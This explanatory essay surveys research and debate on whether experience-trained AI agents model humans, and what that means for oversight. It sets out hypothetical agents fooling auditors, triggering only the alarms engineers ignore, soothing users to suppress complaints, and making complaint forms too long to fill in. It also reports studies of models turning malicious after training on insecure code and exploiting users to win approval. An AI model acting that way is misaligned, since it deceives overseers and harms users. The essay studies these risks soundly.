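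The agreement was still slight, at 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. The models also all learned from human data, since people chose what to photograph as well as what to write. The hypothesis has been tested less on agents that learned from their own actions.

AlphaZero provides some evidence that separate training runs learn similar concepts. When McGrath and colleagues examined a second run, the same concepts emerged at similar stages and in similar layers. But both runs used the same kind of network and the same rules of chess, which made similar results more likely.

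In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues present evidence against convergence. They probed a different chess program, a transformer that learned to predict good moves and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but fell to between 50% (no better than guessing) and 65% in the deep ones. Accuracy also fell when the researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on a variant with shuffled starting positions, dropping from 84% to 72% for knights on strong squares. They conclude that the program's internal representations become less like human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move.

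A more ordinary explanation for the fading is that the last layers have to produce a move, and the network may discard information once it has used it, as AlphaZero may have done with threats. The poor results with shuffled positions are more worrying, because they suggest that what looked like a general concept was partly memorisation of familiar positions. This program learned by prediction rather than self-play, so the weakness isn't unique to learning from experience.

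The reasoning experiments seem to conflict with the convergence in AlphaZero, since Sullivan and Koller's models diverged despite starting from the same place and training on the same problems. The two results are compatible if we distinguish concepts from the words used to express them. The rules of chess make a threat to the king matter to any good player, but a maths problem doesn't determine which words a model should use to work out the answer. Words are a convention, like the side of the corridor on which people pass. Experience may therefore push agents towards similar concepts while leaving them free to express those concepts differently.

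Whether it would push them towards human concepts of people depends on what they have to do. Suppose a user skips exercise because of tiredness *T* or annoyance *A*, which vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An assistant that only has to decide whether to suggest a run may store a single quantity,

*q* = 0.6*T* + 0.8*A*,

which predicts whether the user will refuse. A probe for tiredness that reads *q* scores an *r*² of 0.36, and a probe for annoyance scores 0.64. An examiner might conclude that the assistant has a poor grasp of both. In fact it has an excellent grasp of something for which English has no common word.

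If the assistant also has to decide when to suggest an early night and when to stop sending messages, *q* is no longer enough. The first decision depends on *T* and the second on *A*, so the assistant has to track both. Similarly, people probably distinguish tiredness from annoyance because they respond to them differently. Agents that deal with people in many ways may therefore learn concepts more familiar to us than agents with one narrow job do. This would be good news about the general agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind, but no experiment has tested it on models of people.

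### Reading expectations from choices

An examiner can also work from behaviour alone. In the procedure that Richens and colleagues used to prove that general agents contain world models, the examiner offers an agent pairs of incompatible goals and infers probabilities from its choices. This requires no access to the network's internals, so it works even if the owner keeps the weights secret, and unlike probes, it doesn't need a new version for each type of network. Richens and colleagues add that when a probe learns from labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the probe.

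With the health assistant, each trial would involve suggesting a run and seeing whether the user goes. Before a set of ten trials, the assistant must signal whether the user will go at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If it switches from "more" to "at most" when *k* reaches 2, the examiner can estimate that it gives the user about a 20% chance of going. The examiner then repeats the questions for mornings after the user has slept less than six hours. If the assistant now switches at *k* = 1, the estimate is about 10%, and the examiner has learned that the assistant connects poor sleep with refusing advice.

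The original theorem assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment, so its procedure recovers the true probabilities. An examiner may care more about the agent's mistakes about people. Richens and colleagues point out that if one assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An examiner could then tell from an assistant's choices that it wrongly expected its user to love running. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which is part of what the examiner wanted to find out.

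The procedure also depends on labels, because the examiner has to state each goal in terms of environment states that someone has defined. "Slept less than six hours" is easy, because the wristband measures it. To find out what the assistant expects of a user who feels patronised, the examiner needs "feels patronised" to be a defined state and the agent to be able to take it as part of a goal. A text-trained agent can at least accept the phrase, though it may not understand it as the examiner does. People would have to teach an agent without language a separate signal for each state, which would give it a human concept it may not have had before.

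An agent's model of people is harder to recover when it includes hidden states such as beliefs, which nobody can observe completely in another person. Cifuentes's extension of the procedure to hidden states works only if the goals refer to those states directly. The procedure is therefore better at revealing what an agent expects people to do than what it takes them to think.

### An experiment that would compare the two

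None of these studies compares how easy it is to read the human models of two agents that predict people equally well, one having learned from text and the other from experience. Chen's chatbot and Zhang's cooking agent differ in size, training and what they needed to know about people, so comparing the accuracy of their probes would reveal little about whether learning from experience makes human models harder to read.

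A fair test could use the cooking game *Overcooked*, in a kitchen where a wall sometimes hides the plates from one cook. Researchers would train three networks of the same size to cook with human partners. The first would begin by training on written accounts of games, with sentences such as "she went left because she thought the plates were still there". The second would train only by cooking. The third would begin with the same amount of text about something without people, such as the weather, to check whether training on any text makes a network's concepts easier to find. The researchers would compare versions that scored similarly and predicted their partners equally well, since a network might otherwise seem harder to read only because it had learned less.

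To compare detection, researchers would count how many labelled games a probe needs to identify where the partner thinks the plates are, rather than where the plates really are. They would then alter the activity the probe reads and see whether the agent goes to meet its partner at the other counter. To compare concept match, they could extract each network's own concepts as Schut and colleagues did, teach them to volunteers through example games, and test whether the volunteers get better at predicting the agent's next move.

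Self-report is the hardest to compare fairly, because the second network doesn't produce language. The researchers could give all three networks the same small component for turning internal activity into sentences, train it on a few hundred labelled games, and then test it on a situation not in those games, such as a partner who has been lied to about the plates. If the second network needed ten times as many labelled games for its probe, experience would have made its model of people harder to find. If its probe worked just as well but its sentences failed in the new situation, the knowledge would be equally easy to find, and the agent would lack only a way to describe it.

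## What difference it makes if agents model people

Researchers who agree that capable agents will probably model people can disagree about whether this is bad. Kumar and Garrabrant think models of humans make an AI system harder to check and make its failures worse. Silver and Sutton expect an agent that can recognise human distress to change its behaviour in response. Byrnes thinks an agent can know a great deal about people without caring about them, and that how much it knows matters less than whether it learned from text or from experience.

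### Checking a transit plan

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who want an advanced AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, so they run it in isolation on data about a made-up city, and then on data about stranger ones to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Each time, the plan looks reasonable and comes with supporting arguments and measurements. The developers then have to decide whether to give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes.

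Kumar and Garrabrant think planners should be more willing to trust a transport plan that looks good if the system that produced it doesn't model humans. Such a system models vehicles, routes and journey times but not what impresses planners, so its plan probably looks good because it is good. A system that also models humans may have tailored its plan partly to the people who judge it.

Suppose that half of the plans a system might produce are good, and that auditors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about auditors, the faults in its bad plans are easy to see, and auditors approve only 10% of them. The probability that an approved plan is good is then

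0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the system has learned what auditors overlook, the auditors might approve 80% of its bad plans. The probability that an approved plan is good then falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, so the developers learn almost nothing from the audit.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. The result is a fairly good measure of what a student knows if they study the subject, but it increasingly measures skill at passing exams if they study only past papers.

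People also don't want to be fooled, so a system that models them well might respect that wish and point out the weaknesses in its plan. But the developers would then have to trust that the system had learned this preference correctly and would act on it, and they began the audit because they weren't sure they could trust the system.

An audit becomes less reliable when the agent knows what people approve of and what they miss. Transit planning also requires a model of people, but an aggregate model of when passengers travel would hardly help a system fool its auditors. For this argument, the important question is therefore whether an agent that learns from experience develops a model of its overseers.

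### When developers make mistakes

Developers with a sound theory of how to build a safe system might still make errors when they build it. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe too, so that a few errors don't lead to disaster. They expect errors to be more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about human preferences, because a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge.

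Developers might want a system to do one limited task but accidentally build one that pursues some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, to one connected to what people want. A system can't set out to give people the opposite of what they want unless it knows what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, whatever the overall risk of catastrophe from such errors.

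A faulty system might also try to break into secure computers, hide what it is doing or manipulate its developers, and a good psychological model would make all of these much easier. Kumar and Garrabrant think designs for modelling people are very close to designs for manipulating them. A system that predicts which alarms a night-shift engineer will investigate could use that prediction to trigger only the alarms the engineer will ignore.

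The last danger they describe here arises even if the developers succeed in making the system care about people. Someone could then blackmail the system by threatening to hurt people unless it cooperated. Such a threat would be unlikely to work on a system that cared only about proving theorems.

### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

Kumar and Garrabrant have two more concerns, which apply mainly if modelling human preferences leads a system to simulate something like a person. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of minds that exist inside a computation. A system predicting how a patient would react to severe pain might run a simulation so detailed that it had whatever makes people's pain matter morally. The simulation might then suffer. Unlike a thermostat's table of times, a detailed model of a user might carry this risk if an agent tested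 a thousand ways of breaking bad news on it.

The other concern is that a system may produce an agent inside itself without anyone intending it. People pursue goals, and one way to predict them is to search for a process that reasons similarly. That process might have goals that neither the developers nor the rest of the system shares. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk, but only slightly.

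They don't present any of these arguments as decisive. They recommend that researchers put more effort into safe systems without human models, an area they considered neglected, alongside work on systems that have them.

### What developers would give up

Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why human models are hard to avoid. Turning every wish into a precise task is difficult, and people leave traces of themselves in the tasks they set. People also nearly always leave something they care about out of an explicit goal, so developers would like a machine to work out what they mean, and nobody knows how to automate that without modelling humans. Finally, modelling people may be the best way to do some jobs well. Developers may want to copy certain human thinking skills, and these may be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

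Developers who avoided human modelling would also lose the use of much existing safety research. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, so the method itself involves human modelling. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an automatic judge might sometimes replace the human one. Some research needs no human model, including work on agents that people can safely interrupt, on containment, and on measuring an agent's side effects. But measures of side effects are most useful for agents that act in the real world, and such agents will probably need to model people.

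In reply to the essay, Shah argued that the loss of performance is unavoidable. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Suppose a system is choosing among 1,024 transit plans. Identifying the one residents want would take 10 bits. If the developers' instructions about cost and safety supply 7 bits, 8 plans remain, and the system has no basis for choosing among them. A system that could supply the other 3 bits would understand the residents quite well, so it would have a human model.

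Shah also doubted that developers would accept a less useful system. He thought research on avoiding human models would matter mainly if countries coordinated very closely, or if one developer got so far ahead that it didn't have to compete. But his argument was about the most useful systems, and he was happy to encourage work on AI for physics and engineering ahead of AI for sales and marketing.

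### Can people oversee an agent without teaching it about themselves?

By 2021, when he talked with Shah, Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, developers might be able to tell from a system's internals whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help them or manipulate them. So developers could enforce a ban on all thinking about people more easily than a ban on manipulation.

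Garrabrant compared the idea to a method for keeping race out of credit scoring. Developers train a second network to predict an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, and then train the scoring network to make those predictions fail. He thought a similar but much better method might keep humans out of a physics system's thinking.

Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic that it could work. He also pointed out that a ban would interfere with oversight, because feedback on an agent's reasoning teaches it about people. An agent that gets feedback only on its results may reach those results by reasoning that nobody has approved. Garrabrant accepted that this was a danger and thought the two risks were so different that researchers should work on both.

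Shah's objection applies more to feedback than to inspection. If developers probe an agent's network without training it on what they find, the probing gives the agent almost no information about them. They cannot then correct bad reasoning directly, but if they dislike what they find, they can discard the agent or change its training and start again. Each such choice conveys only a little about their judgement.

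Shah also thought a physics system without human models would be fairly safe if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it would need to understand them before it could behave well for a while and then successfully turn on them. He was much more afraid of a vastly smarter one. If it had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and act against them. He hoped that an agent trained under human oversight would at least have learned to try to do what its overseers wanted.

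Garrabrant did not want to rely on physics systems forever. He hoped they might provide some technology, possibly brain scanning, that made the rest of the problem easier. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Neither based his view on data, and much of their disagreement was about how well people will be able to oversee a system's reasoning.

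### An agent that notices distress

Silver and Sutton see a benefit in what Kumar and Garrabrant consider a danger. An agent that learns from experience can adapt if, for example, a pandemic changes how people live, while a system that can't learn after its release may become unsuited to its surroundings. Silver and Sutton think the agent's ability to notice and respond to people's distress may matter even more.

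Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing long-term goals by itself gives people fewer opportunities to step in. It would help if the agent reacted to the first signs of distress, because people wouldn't have to discover the harm, work out its cause and retrain the agent. Silver and Sutton also want people's reactions to correct the agent's reward over time. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them if someone games the system, and say that, as with human goals, perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

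For the safeguard to work, the agent must respond to distress by removing its cause. The fitness assistant from earlier is a test case. Its plan of hard evening runs scored 2.5, and its plan of daytime walks scored 1.75. Suppose each complaint from the user now lowers its score by 2 points. The exhausted user will complain with probability 0.8 if the assistant keeps recommending runs, but never complains about walks. The assistant could also keep recommending runs and send reassuring messages, which work better if it knows what this user likes to hear.

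| Choice | Chance of a complaint | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, no reassurance | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Walks | 0 | 1.75 |
| Runs, clumsy reassurance | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Runs, skilful reassurance | 0.2 | 2.1 |

An assistant that can recognise distress but is bad at soothing people will switch to walks, as Silver and Sutton hope. One with a better model of the user will keep the user exhausted and use reassurance to prevent most complaints. Doubling the penalty for a complaint to 4 points makes walks the better choice again, because skilful reassurance scores only 1.7. But if a still better model lets the assistant cut the chance of a complaint to 0.1, reassurance scores 2.1 again and beats walks.

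An agent therefore needs a human model to correct itself in this way, but having one does not ensure that it will. Without one, it wouldn't recognise distress, so people would have to notice and stop the harm themselves. A good model lets the agent recognise distress early, but its response depends on its reward and on what its training has led it to pursue.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

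Byrnes develops this point in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* with an example about a queue. Someone sees Ahmed standing in line and learns that he wants ice cream, that people who stand there get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already wants ice cream.

Most people would get more than facts from seeing Ahmed, because they have some desire to fit in and do what others do, especially if they like or admire him. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he regards as part of the human brain's reward function. An agent without such drives would learn only the facts, however well it understood Ahmed. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking so that they can kill them, and an intelligent sociopath can pass the Sally and Anne test.

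In text pre-training, by contrast, predicting what a person would write and writing it are the same operation for the language model. If the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context. If people in its training text usually comfort a grieving friend, the model will tend to write comforting words too, without any reward for doing so.

People and robots have no such direct link between watching and acting. Someone who sees Ahmed join a queue predicts what they will see next, but to join the queue themselves they have to send commands to their own legs. People do imitate one another, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because a friend they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

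So two agents could predict people equally well and treat them very differently. Byrnes counts a chatbot's friendliness as some evidence that it will behave decently, with various caveats. He would not draw the same conclusion from an experience-driven agent's friendliness, which might be only a means to earn reward. If cooperation earns reward in 95% of situations, he argues, an agent that has learned to cooperate in those may still not cooperate in the other 5%.

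One commenter on the essay was less sure that reinforcement learning produces such calculating agents. It might leave an agent with many separate attractions and aversions that don't necessarily form a coherent plan. Many human values seem to work this way. An agent with a strong aversion to upsetting people might then avoid it even in the 5% of cases where upsetting them would benefit the agent.

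Byrnes's claim that knowledge of people doesn't produce concern for them doesn't depend on human models being illegible. Examiners who could read an agent's expectations perfectly might find that it correctly predicted its user's pain and went ahead anyway. They would have a better chance of stopping it, but it would care no more about the user. The audit argument does depend on some illegibility. If auditors could see which features of a transit plan the system had included only to win approval, they could ignore those features and judge the rest. Garrabrant's case for a ban also depends on being unable to tell harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Evidence about legibility therefore bears more on the case for avoiding human models than on Byrnes's claim.

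### Text-trained systems after reinforcement learning

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes chatbots in a way that supports part of Byrnes's view. A language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Researchers have found that language models represent the assistant with some of the same internal features they use for characters in text. Strengthening a feature linked to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm makes the assistant show more of that trait. In such a system, the model of people used to predict others also helps determine how the system itself behaves.

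That influence can be harmful, because human text also contains liars and villains. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. They argue that malicious people are more likely than helpful ones to write such code, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious character. The training did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. An agent that had never learned from text would have no human characters, good or bad, to draw on.

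Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains, or whether it will hold as training changes. Reinforcement learning is the obvious test. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that lead to a desired result. He expects the second method to make an artificial superintelligence (ASI) ruthless unless its developers find a way to prevent it. For example, a system trained not to lie may instead learn to avoid getting caught.

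Byrnes believed that language models still owed nearly all of their abilities to imitation, so he did not think they were ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and hoping they develop new sciences. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the only way that would work for so long is to judge ideas by their results, and that this would gradually erase the influence of human text.

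A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so Byrnes should be less confident that the models' abilities come from imitation. The commenter also suggested that a system that starts out imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learns to pursue results, since humans make long-term plans and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes replied that language models don't imitate how a person learns and changes over months, so he doubted that they could make open-ended discoveries through imitation.

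The evidence so far suggests that learning from human text gives some protection, but that reward can override it. Byrnes had already noted a small but growing amount of callous behaviour in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval learned to exploit the few users who rewarded harmful advice, even though it had learned from human text and had safety training. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that a model often carried out attacks in tests even where it said, when asked directly, that they would harm real people. However, the model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated.

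Byrnes's contrast between learning from text and learning from experience therefore seems a matter of degree. The more a text-trained system learns from results, the less its developers can assume that it treats people the way the people in its training text would.

### Three transit planners

Suppose a city tries three equally capable systems, one with no model of people, one that learned about people from text, and one that learned about them from experience. Each designs the city's transit network and then runs it.

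| | No human model | Learned from text | Learned from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Approval is good evidence, but the plan may neglect needs that nobody specified | Approval is weaker evidence, though auditors may be able to read the system's reasoning | Approval is weaker evidence once the system knows its auditors, and its reasoning may not be in words |
| Manipulation | Very difficult until the system learns about people | The system knows how, but habits from human text may restrain it | The system knows how, and restraint depends on what its rewards have taught it |
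| Correction | People have to notice harm and step in | The system can understand complaints and may respond as a considerate person would | The system can notice distress early, but may remove either the cause or the signs |

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument favours the experience-driven planner in audits, but it also implies that this planner's first audit should be more reliable than its twentieth. The planner may never have met an auditor before the first audit, and by the twentieth it may have learned which pages auditors skip. Even the first audit of the text-trained planner is open to doubt, because that planner has already learned about auditors from text.

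Shah would expect the first planner to leave out much of what residents want. He would also expect it to lose its advantage on manipulation if it became far more capable, because it could then learn about people quickly. He would rather have people oversee a planner's reasoning closely, even though it will learn about them in the process.

Byrnes disagrees most with Silver and Sutton about how the third planner would respond to complaints. Suppose its reward falls with every complaint about a late bus. It can put more buses on the route or make the complaint form so long that passengers give up. Silver and Sutton expect it to recognise that passengers are unhappy and improve the service. Byrnes expects it to do so only while that earns more reward. The city could test this by offering the planner both options in a realistic simulation where the longer form is the cheaper way to reduce complaints.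 If the planner still added buses, that would be some evidence against Byrnes, provided it didn't know it was being tested.
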